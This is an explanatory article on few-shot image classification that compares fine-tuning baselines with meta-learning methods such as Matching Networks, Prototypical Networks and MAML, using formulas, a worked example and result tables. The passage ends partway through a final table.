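# Fine-tuning as a baseline for few-shot learning, and what happens when test tasks differ from pretraining tasks

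## What is few-shot classification, and where does fine-tuning enter?

Few-shot classification is the problem of recognising new classes from a few labelled examples of each, typically one or five. Most of the research concerns images. An ordinary image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures per class, which don't exist for some classes. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites the rarity of some species and the cost of human labelling. Training a deep network from scratch on five pictures doesn't work, so the usual methods first train a model on a large labelled collection of other classes and reuse what it learned. Fine-tuning, the simplest of these methods, trains an ordinary classifier on the large collection, then continues gradient training on the few new examples. Meta-learning, the main alternative, trains a model on many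 small tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one.

### One task, step by step

In a few-shot classification task, a model might have to distinguish five bird species that played no part in its training, given one labelled photograph of each. Those five photographs form the support set, the only labelled examples the model can use to adapt. Another 16 photographs of each species, 80 in all, form the query set. The model assigns each of these to one of the five species, and its accuracy on the task is the share it gets right. This is a 5-way 1-shot task, where "way" is the number of candidate classes and "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class. Random guessing scores 1/N on average on an N-way task, or 20% here, and accuracy figures in this literature mean little unless they are compared with that chance level.

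The support set and query set together make one episode. Accuracy on a single episode is very noisy, since one odd photograph can misrepresent a whole species, so researchers average over hundreds of episodes. Chen and colleagues average over 600. One of their 5-way 1-shot results is 42.11%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.71 points. An interval of that width over 600 episodes implies a standard deviation of about nine points across episodes, so a single episode could easily come out at 33% or 51%.

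The classes in the large pretraining collection are called base classes, and the unseen classes at test time are called novel classes. The network has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the head turns those features into class scores. The head is usually a single layer with one weight vector per class. A head trained on 64 base classes has no output for a novel class such as puffin, so a fine-tuned classifier needs a new head. The backbone can be fine-tuned as well or left unchanged. Chen and colleagues freeze it and train only the new head.

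### Meta-learning by episodes

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, followed the principle that "test and train conditions must match". A network that will be tested on episodes should therefore be trained on them too. Each training episode is a small task sampled from the base classes, with its own support and query sets, and training adjusts the network until it does well on the queries. The label numbers have no fixed meaning across episodes. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a study of shape bias that trained its own Matching Networks, the training procedure randomly reassigns the labels to new image classes after each update, so the network can't memorise that label 3 means "dog" and has to work out what each label means from the support set.

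Matching Networks compute a feature vector for every support example and compare the query with each of them. The prediction is a weighted vote over the support labels,

$$\hat{y}=\sum_i a(\hat{x},x_i)\,y_i,\qquad a(\hat{x},x_i)=\frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\,g(x_i))}}{\sum_j e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\,g(x_j))}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the networks that embed the query and the support examples, and $c$ is cosine similarity. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct query labels given the support set, averaged over episodes. No gradient step is necessary at test time.

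Prototypical Networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, introduced, compute one average feature vector $\mathbf{c}_k$ per class and score a query by its distance to each average:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,\mathbf{c}_k)}}{\sum_{k'}e^{-d(f(x),\,\mathbf{c}_{k'})}}.$$

Training minimises the negative log-probability of the true class over the queries of each episode. With one shot, each class average $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the example itself, so the method is the same as Matching Networks if both use the same distance. With squared Euclidean distance, the classifier is a linear head with weights $2\mathbf{c}_k$ and bias $-\mathbf{c}_k^\top\mathbf{c}_k$, which are computed from the class averages rather than fitted by gradient descent.

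MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, computes a gradient on the support set and takes one or a few steps with the whole network. Its training looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which those steps work well:

$$\theta'_T=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\text{support}}_T(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_T \mathcal{L}^{\text{query}}_T(\theta'_T).$$

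During training, MAML takes a gradient step on a task's labeled examples, measures the loss on the queries, and uses that loss to update the weights it had before the step. At test time, MAML is fine-tuning. It differs from the simple baseline in how it gets its starting weights.

### The test collections

Five collections come up again and again:

- miniImageNet has 100 classes of everyday photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection, with 600 small colour images per class. The usual split, from Ravi and Larochelle, is 64 base, 16 validation and 20 novel classes.
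- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, so its classes look much alike.
- Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn once by 20 different people.
- Meta-Dataset combines ten image collections, among them aircraft, fungi, sketches and traffic signs, and varies the way and the shot between episodes.
- BSCD-FSL (Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning) pairs pretraining on everyday photographs with tests on diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays.

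### A baseline that looked weak

Fine-tuning entered the few-shot literature as a baseline for new methods to beat. Vinyals and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the base classes and used it in several ways. In one, they compared its last-layer features by cosine similarity, with no adaptation. In another, they trained a small softmax classifier on the support set. They describe fine-tuning the features as well, so the backbone presumably changed along with the head. They warned that this "yields massive overfitting", though it could still bring gains with strong regularisation. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, the fine-tuned classifier reached 86.0%, against 98.1% for Matching Networks. It also trailed on miniImageNet.

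A year later Ravi and Larochelle (2017), in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, proposed a meta-learner that learns the update rule for another network. It is built on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They were responding to a "general belief" that gradient training of large models takes many steps over many examples, which their own baseline seemed to support. Larochelle's lecture slides, *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning* (2018), reprint the results page, where a table lists those figures beside the others from the period.

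| Method, 5-way miniImageNet | Source | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained classifier, cosine matching | Vinyals and colleagues | 36.6% | 46.0% |
| Pretrained classifier, fine-tuned softmax | Vinyals and colleagues | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| Matching Networks, best variant | Vinyals and colleagues | 46.6% | 60.0% |
| Pretrained classifier, fine-tuned | Larochelle | 28.86% | 49.79% |
| Pretrained classifier, nearest neighbour | Larochelle | 41.08% | 51.04% |
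| LSTM meta-learner | Larochelle | 43.44% | 60.60% |
| MAML | Finn and colleagues | 48.70% | 63.11% |
| Prototypical Networks | Snell and colleagues | 49.42% | 68.20% |

The 28.86% is nine points above guessing but twelve points below the nearest-neighbour baseline, which compared pretrained features without any further training. Ravi and Larochelle explained that they did not regularise the model and that it overfitted within very few updates, especially with one example per class. They took this as an argument for meta-learning the starting weights.

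That inference is weak. When a fine-tuned classifier does worse than its counterpart without fine-tuning, that is at least as much evidence of a poor fine-tuning procedure as of a flaw in fine-tuning itself, and Vinyals and colleagues had reached 38.4% with a similar procedure the year before. (The two figures come from different selections of ImageNet classes and different code, so they aren't strictly comparable.) The 2016 gap was also narrower than it appears in the table, because the best Matching Network had an extra component that let the features of each example depend on the rest of the support set, and was itself fine-tuned. The plain version scored 41.2% and 56.2%, three and five points ahead of the fine-tuned classifier.

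None of this slowed the field much. Finn and colleagues reported the 28.86% in their own results, where MAML scored almost twenty points higher. Papers also labelled the figures differently. Snell and colleagues list 28.86% and 49.79% as a nearest-neighbour result, while Chen and colleagues give the actual nearest-neighbour figures, 41.08% and 51.04%, as the reported score of a baseline that trains a new head. These papers therefore contain two "baselines" that differ by twelve points at one shot but are credited to the same source.

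In 2018, preliminary Meta-Dataset results in Larochelle's slides still seemed to confirm the ordering. Among five methods trained only on ImageNet, Prototypical Networks had an average rank of 1.35 and fine-tuning 3.4. But MAML came last at 4.05, behind the fine-tuning baseline it had easily beaten on miniImageNet. The following year, Chen and colleagues reran the comparison under the same conditions for every method and concluded that earlier work had "severely underestimated" the baseline.

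### How a test task can differ from pretraining

The mildest difference is new classes in the same domain. In standard miniImageNet tests, the 20 novel classes are everyday photographs, like the 64 base classes. Even within a domain, the distance between new and old classes can vary a great deal. Vinyals and colleagues ran 5-way 1-shot tests on full ImageNet twice, once holding out 118 random classes and once holding out all 118 classes of dog. The baseline was Inception, a strong classifier of the time, with cosine matching on its features and no fine-tuning. It scored 87.6% on the random classes and 59.8% on the dogs. Matching on raw pixels scored about 42% both times, so the advantage of the pretrained features shrank from 46 points to 18. The photographs contained enough information to tell the dogs apart, since a version of Inception trained on every class, dogs included, scored about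 99%.

Matching Networks did no better on the dogs, where their accuracy fell from 93.2% to 58.8%. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that the drop came from the training episodes, which mixed random classes, while the test required telling similar classes apart. That mismatch may well explain part of the drop, but the plain classifier lost 28 points without any episodes in its training. A good share of the loss therefore probably comes from features that were never trained to distinguish breeds.

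A new domain changes the kind of input as well as the classes, as when a network trained on photographs is tested on X-rays. Chen and colleagues used a smaller shift, with base classes from miniImageNet and novel classes from CUB. They also distinguish this setting from domain adaptation, an older field in which the domain changes but the classes usually stay the same. In an early cross-domain test, Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on Omniglot and tested them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On 10-way 1-shot tasks, Matching Networks got 72% and the baseline classifier got about 63%. On Omniglot itself, Matching Networks had reached 93.8% with 20 candidate classes instead of 10.

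The rule from input to label can also change while the inputs stay the same. Finn and colleagues showed this with sine waves, using regression instead of classification. Each task is a wave with its own amplitude (0.1 to 5.0) and phase (0 to $\pi$), and the network must predict the wave's height at $x$ after seeing a few sample points. The same $x$ therefore has a different right answer in every task. An ordinary network pretrained on all the tasks together minimizes squared error by outputting the average wave. If amplitude and phase are uniform over their ranges, that average is a wave with an amplitude of about 1.6, which fits hardly any task. Fine-tuning the pretrained network on five points failed badly, whereas MAML recovered the curve, including stretches with no sample points.

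The test waves were within range in every respect, so this failure differs from domain shift. An equivalent with photographs would be sorting the same birds by species in one task and by whether they are flying in the next. Pretraining on species labels does little to make a backbone keep information about flight.

### Two meanings of "collapse"

When researchers report that a method collapses on unfamiliar tasks, they may mean that its accuracy is far below its score on familiar tasks, perhaps close to guessing, or that it does worse than other methods on the same tasks. The first can easily happen without the second. In the MNIST test, Matching Networks lost more than twenty points and still led the baseline by nine. On the dogs, the accuracy of both methods collapsed, but Matching Networks lost 34 points to the baseline's 28, and went from leading by almost six points to trailing by one.

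Huisman and Plaat use the relative sense when they compare fine-tuning with MAML and Reptile, a simpler method of the same family. They find that ordinary pretraining produces more diverse features than either, and argue that fine-tuning can use that diversity on tasks outside the training distribution, where MAML and Reptile may fail. This is compatible with fine-tuning doing poorly on those tasks, because a method can lose thirty points of accuracy under a shift and still be the best one available.

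## How is a pretrained classifier fine-tuned on a handful of examples?

"Fine-tuning" refers to several procedures, which differ in how they initialize the new head and how much of the network they update.

### From pretraining to prediction

Pretraining is ordinary supervised learning. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the features that a backbone with weights $\theta$ computes for image $x$, and let $v_c$ be the head's weight vector for base class $c$. The score $v_c^\top f_\theta(x)$ is that class's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct class:

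$$\min_{\theta,V}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log\frac{e^{v_y^\top f_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{c}e^{v_c^\top f_\theta(x)}}+R(\theta).$$

Here $D$ is the set of base-class images and $R$ is a penalty on large weights. The loss doesn't depend on episodes, so one pretrained network can be used for tasks of any way and shot. In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) used the same settings on all their standard benchmarks and criticized some meta-learning work for retuning its settings for each combination of way and shot.

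Fine-tuning usually replaces the old head with a new layer on the features, with one weight vector $w_k$ and one bias $b_k$ for each of the $N$ novel classes. Dhillon and colleagues instead keep the old head and stack the new one on top of it, so that the new head receives the base-class logits. A network pretrained on 64 classes then represents an image of a puffin as 64 numbers, roughly its resemblance to each base class. They do this because images of one class cluster more tightly in the logits than in the hidden features. When they tried the usual replacement on miniImageNet, accuracy fell by about four points at one shot and rose by about one point at five shots, so keeping the old head seems to matter mainly when examples are scarcest.

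Adaptation uses the same cross-entropy, now on the support set $S$:

$$L_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}-\log\frac{e^{w_y^\top f_\theta(x)+b_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{w_k^\top f_\theta(x)+b_k}}.$$

After fine-tuning, each query gets the class with the highest score. The loss is nearly the same as in pretraining, but it is averaged over 5 or 25 images instead of the 38,400 in miniImageNet's base classes. A large network can fit so few images in many ways, and a low support loss doesn't show which of these would also work on the queries. With one example per class, none can be held out for validation, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to be chosen using other data. Nakamura and Harada (2019), in *Revisiting Fine-Tuning for Few-Shot Learning*, chose both on separate validation classes, while Dhillon and colleagues tuned theirs by hand on 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet's validation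 classes.

### Training only the head

Chen and colleagues' Baseline method freezes $\theta$ and trains only a linear head, using 100 iterations per task on batches of four support images. Because the features are fixed, this amounts to logistic regression on a handful of points, a convex problem with no bad local minima. The remaining risk is that, with so few support images, the learned boundary between two classes is in the wrong place.

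Their second method, Baseline++, scores a class by the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the features:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\tau_k\cos(w_k,\,f_\theta(x))}}{\sum_j e^{\tau_j\cos(w_j,\,f_\theta(x))}}.$$

The scale $\tau_k$ is a trainable number for each class. It is needed because a cosine lies between −1 and 1. Without it, a 5-way classifier could not give any class a probability above $e/(e+4e^{-1})$, or about 65%, so the loss would stay well above zero however good the features were.

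Baseline++ also uses the cosine head during pretraining, which probably accounts for most of its effect. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a feature vector, so the backbone can lower its loss only by giving images of the same class features that point in similar directions. Chen and colleagues describe this as reducing the variation within a class. At test time, they freeze the backbone again and learn new weight vectors from the support set.

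It is also possible to compute the new head without any training. If weights and features both have length one, the score $w_k^\top f_\theta(x)$ is highest when the two are equal, which suggests using the support features themselves as weights:

$$w_k=\frac{\mu_k}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert},\qquad \mu_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x\in S_k}f_\theta(x),\qquad b_k=0.$$

$S_k$ is the set of support images of class $k$. Setting the weights this way is called support-based initialisation, or weight imprinting. In Dhillon and colleagues' version, $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the base-class logits with negative values set to zero. Without further training, the result is a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a query to the class whose average support feature is closest in angle. It resembles a Prototypical Network whose backbone was not trained on episodes.

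Dhillon and colleagues report that starting from these weights instead of random ones was critical to their results. This may help explain why Ravi and Larochelle's early fine-tuned baseline trailed plain nearest-neighbour matching by twelve points at one shot. With one example per class, nearest-neighbour matching by angle and an imprinted head give the same predictions. Fine-tuning from imprinted weights therefore starts at the nearest-neighbour solution, whereas fine-tuning with a random head has to learn it from five images.

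### A worked example

Suppose a task has two classes, puffin and gull, with one support photograph each, and the backbone outputs two features. The puffin photograph has features (4, 3) and the gull photograph (0, 2). Dividing each by its length gives the imprinted weights:

$$w_{\text{puffin}}=(0.8,\;0.6),\qquad w_{\text{gull}}=(0,\;1).$$

A query with features (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8). It scores 0.96 for puffin and 0.80 for gull, so the classifier predicts puffin. Without a scale factor, the softmax gives puffin a probability of only 54.0%.

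For one gradient step on the head, the support loss has to come first. Each support photograph scores 1 for its own class and 0.6 for the other, which makes the probability of the correct class 59.9% and leaves an error of 0.401. The gradient for a weight vector is the average, over the support images, of the predicted probability minus the correct answer, times the normalised features:

$$\frac{\partial L_S}{\partial w_{\text{puffin}}}=\tfrac12\big[-0.401\,(0.8,\,0.6)+0.401\,(0,\,1)\big]=(-0.161,\;0.080).$$

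The gradient for the gull weights is the exact opposite, and the two bias gradients are zero. With a learning rate of 1, chosen large so that the change is visible, the step subtracts these gradients:

$$w_{\text{puffin}}=(0.961,\;0.520),\qquad w_{\text{gull}}=(-0.161,\;1.080).$$

The support photographs now get a probability of 63.7% for their own classes, and the query's probability of being a puffin rises from 54.0% to 55.6%. However, the step doesn't change any predictions. The difference $w_{\text{puffin}}-w_{\text{gull}}$ decides between the two classes, and it went from (0.8, −0.4) to (1.121, −0.561), which is 1.4 times as long but points in the same direction. The classifier therefore still labels an image a gull if its second feature is more than twice its first, and it will do so after any number of plain gradient steps on this head.

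With more classes or more shots, the symmetry breaks and the boundaries can move. Still, the example fits one-shot results in practice. Nakamura and Harada tested five ResNets, a common family of image networks, on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks. Fine-tuning did not raise validation accuracy for any of them, so they kept the initial weights. A sixth network, the older VGG-16, gained about four to six points.

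The result is different if the backbone can change. Suppose each feature has a trainable gain that multiplies it before normalisation, with both gains starting at 1. A gradient step on the gains, with the same loss, learning rate and starting point, changes them to 1.077 and 0.923, so the first feature counts for more. An image is now classified as a gull only if its second original feature is more than 2.33 times its first. This shift comes entirely from one photograph of a puffin. It changes the classification of a query with features (1, 2.2) from gull to puffin, which is an improvement only if the bird really is a puffin, and the support set has no information about that.

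### Changing the backbone, wholly or in part

Full fine-tuning minimises $L_S$ over $\theta$ and the head together, which could overfit when there are so few examples. Nakamura and Harada note that their largest network, ResNet-152, has about 60 million adjustable weights, while a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 labelled images. They compared training everything, training only the head, and training the head along with the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each feature and then apply a trainable gain and offset, like the gains in the example. Training everything helped most when the novel classes came from a different domain.

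Other researchers leave the backbone's own weights alone and train small added modules instead. Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters*, argue that five or so images per class are too few for updating such a large number of weights. Their method, TSA, adds a small matrix $\alpha_l$ alongside each convolutional layer $f_l$ of a frozen network, so that the layer's output for input $h$ becomes

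$$f_l(h)+\alpha_l h.$$

The matrix acts at every position in the image and mixes only the channels. A further matrix $A$ transforms the final features, and a nearest-centroid classifier makes the prediction:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(A f_\alpha(x),\,\mu_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(A f_\alpha(x),\,\mu_j)}},$$

where $f_\alpha$ is the adapted network and $\mu_k$ is now the average of the transformed support features of class $k$. $A$ starts as the identity matrix. Forty gradient steps on the support cross-entropy then train $A$ and all the $\alpha_l$, which together amount to about 13% of the backbone's size. Li and colleagues also factorised the largest matrices into thinner ones, which cut this to about 4% with comparable accuracy.

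With only one support example per class, the nearest-centroid loss uses that example as the class average, so that example's similarity to its class average is always exactly 1. Fine-tuning can then lower the loss only by pushing the classes further apart, and training provides no signal about what different images of the same class have in common.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Efficient Few-shot Adaptation for Vision Transformers*, designed a counterpart, eTT, for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches. In each layer, every patch takes in a weighted average of value vectors $V$ from all the patches, with weights that come from comparing its own vector in $Q$ with the key vectors $K$. eTT appends a few trainable keys and values, called a prefix, to every layer:

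$$\text{output}=\text{Attn}(Q,[K;P_K])\,[V;P_V].$$

All of them derive from one trainable vector per novel class, which starts as an average of that class's support patches, weighted towards the foreground object. Imprinting uses the same idea, and starting from random values instead lowered average accuracy on Meta-Dataset by almost two points. Each layer also gets two trainable offset vectors, meant to adjust for a change of domain, and an extra loss term keeps the prefix close to the class averages. The trainable parts make up about 9% of the network. Xu and colleagues pretrained the backbone on the base images without using the labels, so it isn't strictly a pretrained classifier.

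The best type of module differed between the two methods. Li and colleagues found that full matrices were among the best choices in ResNets, whereas in the transformer simple offsets beat matrices by about two points. The case for small modules also rests on the assumption that full fine-tuning overfits. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*. On nearly every backbone they tried, full fine-tuning did better than TSA or eTT, as long as the backbone and the head had separate learning rates.

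### Why the backbone and the head need different learning rates

A randomly initialized head contains no information about the novel classes, so its weights must change a lot in a few dozen steps. The pretrained backbone needs only small changes. If both use the same learning rate, either the head learns too slowly or the backbone changes too much.

The order in which they learn matters as well. The gradient reaches the backbone through the head, since the derivative of one image's loss with respect to its features is

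$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=\sum_k\big(p_k-\mathbf 1[k=y]\big)\,w_k.$$

If the $w_k$ are random, the first steps push the features in random directions, and large steps can distort useful features. Imprinted weights avoid much of this, because each $w_k$ already points towards the examples of its class.

The number of weights also helps explain why fine-tuning changes the backbone's features more than the new head. Adam, the optimiser that Dhillon and colleagues use, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. Their learning rate is 0.00005 for the whole network, and they make two updates in each of 25 epochs, so a weight can move by about 0.0025 in total. Across the backbone's 36 million weights, such small moves in coordinated directions add up to a large change in the features. The new head takes 80 base classes as input,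 so it has only 400 weights in a 5-way task, and because each starts at around 0.1 in size, a change of 0.0025 barely affects the head.

When Dhillon and colleagues froze the backbone, accuracy on miniImageNet was 58.4% at one shot and 75.5% at five, which they took as evidence that freezing restricts performance. But the imprinted head had scored 58.5% and 75.6% without any training. At that learning rate, training probably hardly changed the head, so the experiment is a weak test of how well a properly trained head can perform on frozen features.

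Published settings vary widely:

| Method | Trained on the support set | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and Baseline++, Chen and colleagues | Head | 100 iterations, batches of 4 |
| Fine-tuning from imprinted weights, Dhillon and colleagues | Whole network | 25 epochs, Adam, rate 0.00005 |
| TSA, Li and colleagues | Added matrices and final transformation | 40 iterations, Adadelta, rates 0.05 and 0.1, or 0.5 and 1 |
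| eTT, Xu and colleagues | Prefix, offsets and final transformation | AdamW, rate 0.0005, or 0.001 for traffic signs |

TSA trains the matrices inside the backbone at half the learning rate of the final transformation. Both rates are ten times higher for datasets not used in pretraining, so the user must know whether a task comes from a new domain. Nakamura and Harada compared three learning rates on 5-shot bird tasks after pretraining on miniImageNet. Validation accuracy was erratic at 0.01 and at 0.001, the rate they had used for pretraining, but rose steadily at 0.0001. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work typically searched for a single learning rate. When they searched for separate backbone and head rates, the best backbone rate was usually much lower than the best head rate.

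### Using the queries as well

All the methods so far ignore the queries until it is time to classify them. Transductive fine-tuning, the version that Dhillon and colleagues recommend as a baseline, also adapts to the unlabelled query images $Q$. It trains all the weights $\Theta$, backbone and head, on

$$\min_\Theta\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}-\log p_\Theta(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}H\big(p_\Theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

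$H$ is the entropy of a prediction. It is zero if one class has all the probability and $\log N$ if all $N$ classes are equally likely, so minimising it makes the predictions more confident. Each epoch has one update for the support term and one for the entropy term.

More confident predictions on the queries can help because the queries show where images of each class lie. One photograph of a puffin may be unusual, but fifteen unlabelled ones will tend to form a group. A boundary that cuts through the group leaves the classifier uncertain about many of its images, and moving the boundary into a gap between groups lowers the entropy. This works if the classes form separate groups and each support image falls in the group for its class.

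In the puffin and gull task, if we start again from the imprinted weights, one step on the entropy of the query (3, 4) with a learning rate of 1 changes $w_{\text{puffin}}-w_{\text{gull}}$ from (0.8, −0.4) to (0.848, −0.336). The entropy term turns this vector, whereas the support loss could only lengthen it. The boundary moves away from (3, 4), and an image is now classified as a gull only if its second feature is more than 2.52 times its first. The query at (1, 2.2) therefore changes from gull to puffin, this time without any change to the backbone.

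That calculation did not use the label of (3, 4). If the bird was actually a gull, the step made a wrong prediction more confident and may have moved a neighbouring query toward the same class. In a two-class task, the entropy term doesn't push the score of a query exactly on the boundary and pushes hardest at a confidence of about 82%, so it most reinforces mistakes that are already fairly confident. Without the support term, the network could reach zero entropy by putting every query in the same class.

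Dhillon and colleagues show one miniImageNet episode in which the benefits outweighed such errors. Many queries moved from far away to close to the support examples of their class, while the support examples hardly moved, and accuracy rose from 64% to 73.3%. Their tests used 15 queries per class, but with one labelled image per class, a single query per class was enough to gain about seven points over ordinary fine-tuning. With five labelled images per class, the queries added little.

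The balance between the two terms shifts as the number of classes $N$ grows, because the maximum entropy rises from about 1.6 in a 5-way task to 5.1 in a 160-way task. On tasks with very many classes, Dhillon and colleagues found that the entropy term far outweighed the support loss and that accuracy fell slightly, so they divided the entropy term by $\log N$.

A transductive result isn't directly comparable with an ordinary one. In a 5-way 1-shot task with 15 queries per class, a transductive method adapts to 80 images, including the 75 queries, while an ordinary method adapts to only the five labelled examples. Batch normalisation can also give a method this advantage unnoticed, if the layers standardise the features with averages taken over the queries. Luo and colleagues flag the scores of their MAML models for this reason and call the advantage unfair.

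### What adaptation costs

Dhillon and colleagues found that transductive fine-tuning took 20.8 seconds on one 5-way 1-shot episode with 15 queries per class, about 300 times as long as the 0.07 seconds a Prototypical Network took with the same backbone. At those speeds, a test over 1,000 episodes would take almost six hours with fine-tuning and a little over a minute with the Prototypical Network.

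The queries account for much of the time. With one query per class instead of 15, the same procedure took 4 seconds. With 15 queries per class, using a backbone with 2.7 million weights instead of 36 million cut the time to 2.85 seconds but lowered 1-shot miniImageNet accuracy by about five points. An imprinted head without gradient steps is as fast as a Prototypical Network.

Luo and colleagues give rougher timings for a wider range of methods. A task usually takes less than a second if its images only need one pass through the network, and several seconds if a linear layer has to be trained. Full fine-tuning takes minutes to hours, depending on the size of the support set. So do TSA and eTT, even though they train far fewer weights, because they still backpropagate gradients through the whole network. *Mind the Gap Between Prototypes and Images in Cross-domain Finetuning* (2024) reports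 about 30 seconds per iteration for TSA. If an iteration is one gradient step, the usual forty steps would take 20 minutes. Because of this running time, the researchers added modules to only two of the network's blocks when they combined TSA with another method.

How much the time spent fine-tuning matters depends on the use. A biologist who wants to sort a year of photographs into five species can fine-tune once and then classify each picture at normal speed. A system that is constantly given new classes must fine-tune for every task, and a transductive one must do so again for every new batch of queries.

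## How does fine-tuning compare with meta-learning when test classes resemble the pretraining classes?

When the novel classes come from the same image collection as the base classes, a carefully trained fine-tuning baseline roughly matches meta-learning with five examples per class and usually trails it by a few points with one example. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, when researchers worked with small images and with networks that are small by today's standards. In newer comparisons, up to 2026, meta-learning does better under some conditions, such as when training images are mislabelled, but it does not show the large general lead that the early papers reported.

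### Rerunning the baseline

Chen and colleagues retrained the baseline and four meta-learners with the same four-layer network, optimiser and data augmentation (random crops, mirror images and colour changes of the training images). The meta-learners were Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks, MAML and Relation Networks. Relation Networks score the similarity of images with a small trained network instead of a fixed distance. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, the baseline reached 62.53%, compared with 51.04% in earlier work. The meta-learners scored between 62.71%, about level with the baseline, and 66.60%, four points above it.

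Augmentation explains most of the rise from 51.04%. Without it, the baseline scored 54.50%, and Chen and colleagues attribute the eight-point difference to overfitting on the base classes. The other three and a half points are hard to interpret because the 51.04% came from nearest-neighbour matching, not a trained head. In Chen and colleagues' own code, nearest-neighbour matching on the pretrained features scored 56.68% at five shots, six points below the trained head, but 44.18% at one shot, two points above it. Some of the baseline's one-shot deficit therefore comes from how it trains the head, not the features.

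The meta-learners were sensitive to such choices too. The 5-shot accuracy of Matching Networks rose from a reported 55.31% to 63.48%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to rescaling the scores before the softmax. The common protocol put Prototypical Networks at a disadvantage because it trained every meta-learner on 5-way episodes, whereas Snell and colleagues had used 20-way episodes for their 5-shot model. With 20-way episodes, Prototypical Networks scored 66.68% instead of 64.24%.

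The baseline might also have done better if Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the backbone too, instead of training only the head. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) compared methods on time-series data for crop types and found that fine-tuning the backbone and head together beat fine-tuning the head alone in every case, though it used 20 examples per class.

### What deeper backbones changed

Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with larger networks. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the four-layer network, then with ResNet-18.

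| Method, 5-way accuracy (%) | CUB 1-shot | CUB 5-shot | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1 → 65.5 | 64.2 → 82.9 | 42.1 → 51.8 | 62.5 → 74.3 |
| Baseline++ | 60.5 → 67.0 | 79.3 → 83.6 | 48.2 → 51.9 | 66.4 → 75.7 |
| Matching Networks | 60.5 → 73.5 | 75.3 → 84.5 | 48.1 → 52.9 | 63.5 → 68.9 |
| Prototypical Networks | 50.5 → 73.0 | 76.4 → 86.6 | 44.4 → 54.2 | 64.2 → 73.7 |
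| MAML | 54.7 → 68.4 | 75.8 → 83.5 | 46.5 → 49.6 | 62.7 → 65.7 |
| Relation Networks | 62.3 → 68.6 | 77.8 → 84.1 | 49.3 → 52.5 | 66.6 → 69.8 |

With the small network, Baseline++, the version with the cosine head, was already competitive, and it beat every meta-learner on 5-shot CUB. Chen and colleagues measured how widely images of one class scatter in feature space, which the cosine head is meant to reduce, and found that the scatter also shrinks as networks get deeper. A deep backbone therefore provides some of the benefit that the cosine head and the meta-learners had added, and the gap between the best and worst methods on 1-shot CUB fell from 15 points to 8. But the larger ResNets also used images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 84 by 84, so depth may not explain the whole change.

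On 5-shot miniImageNet, the gaps widened instead, from 4 points to 10, and the two baselines scored highest. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because miniImageNet's classes differ more in meaning than CUB's.

Meta-learning kept a clear lead on 1-shot CUB. With ResNet-18, the baseline scored 65.51% and Matching Networks 73.49%, a gap far larger than the confidence intervals of about 0.9 points. With ResNet-34, the gap was still 5.5 points. Meta-learning also led on 1-shot Omniglot, where the baseline reached 94.89% and the meta-learners 97.22% to 98.57%. The baseline misclassified 5.1% of the queries, compared with 1.4% for MAML. At five shots, every method scored above 99% on Omniglot.

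Chen and colleagues attribute the Omniglot result to overfitting to the base classes, because they used no data augmentation there. The baseline did best on validation data after only five passes through the training set. But the meta-learners were also trained without augmentation, so if they overfitted less, that is an advantage of training on episodes, at least when there is no good way to augment the data.

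### Plain and transductive fine-tuning on four benchmarks

Dhillon and colleagues used a much larger backbone and fine-tuned all of it. They tested on miniImageNet and three other datasets. tieredImageNet has 608 ImageNet classes, with base and novel classes drawn from different broad categories. CIFAR-FS and FC-100 both divide the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images. CIFAR-FS splits the classes at random, while FC-100 keeps related classes on the same side of the split.

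The first three columns of the table show scores for the untrained imprinted head, plain fine-tuning, and transductive fine-tuning. The last column shows the published scores of MetaOptNet, a meta-learner that fits a linear support vector machine to each episode's features. MetaOptNet was the strongest earlier method on most of these benchmarks.

| 5-way accuracy (%) | Imprinted head | Plain fine-tuning | Transductive fine-tuning | MetaOptNet |
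|---|---|---|---|---|
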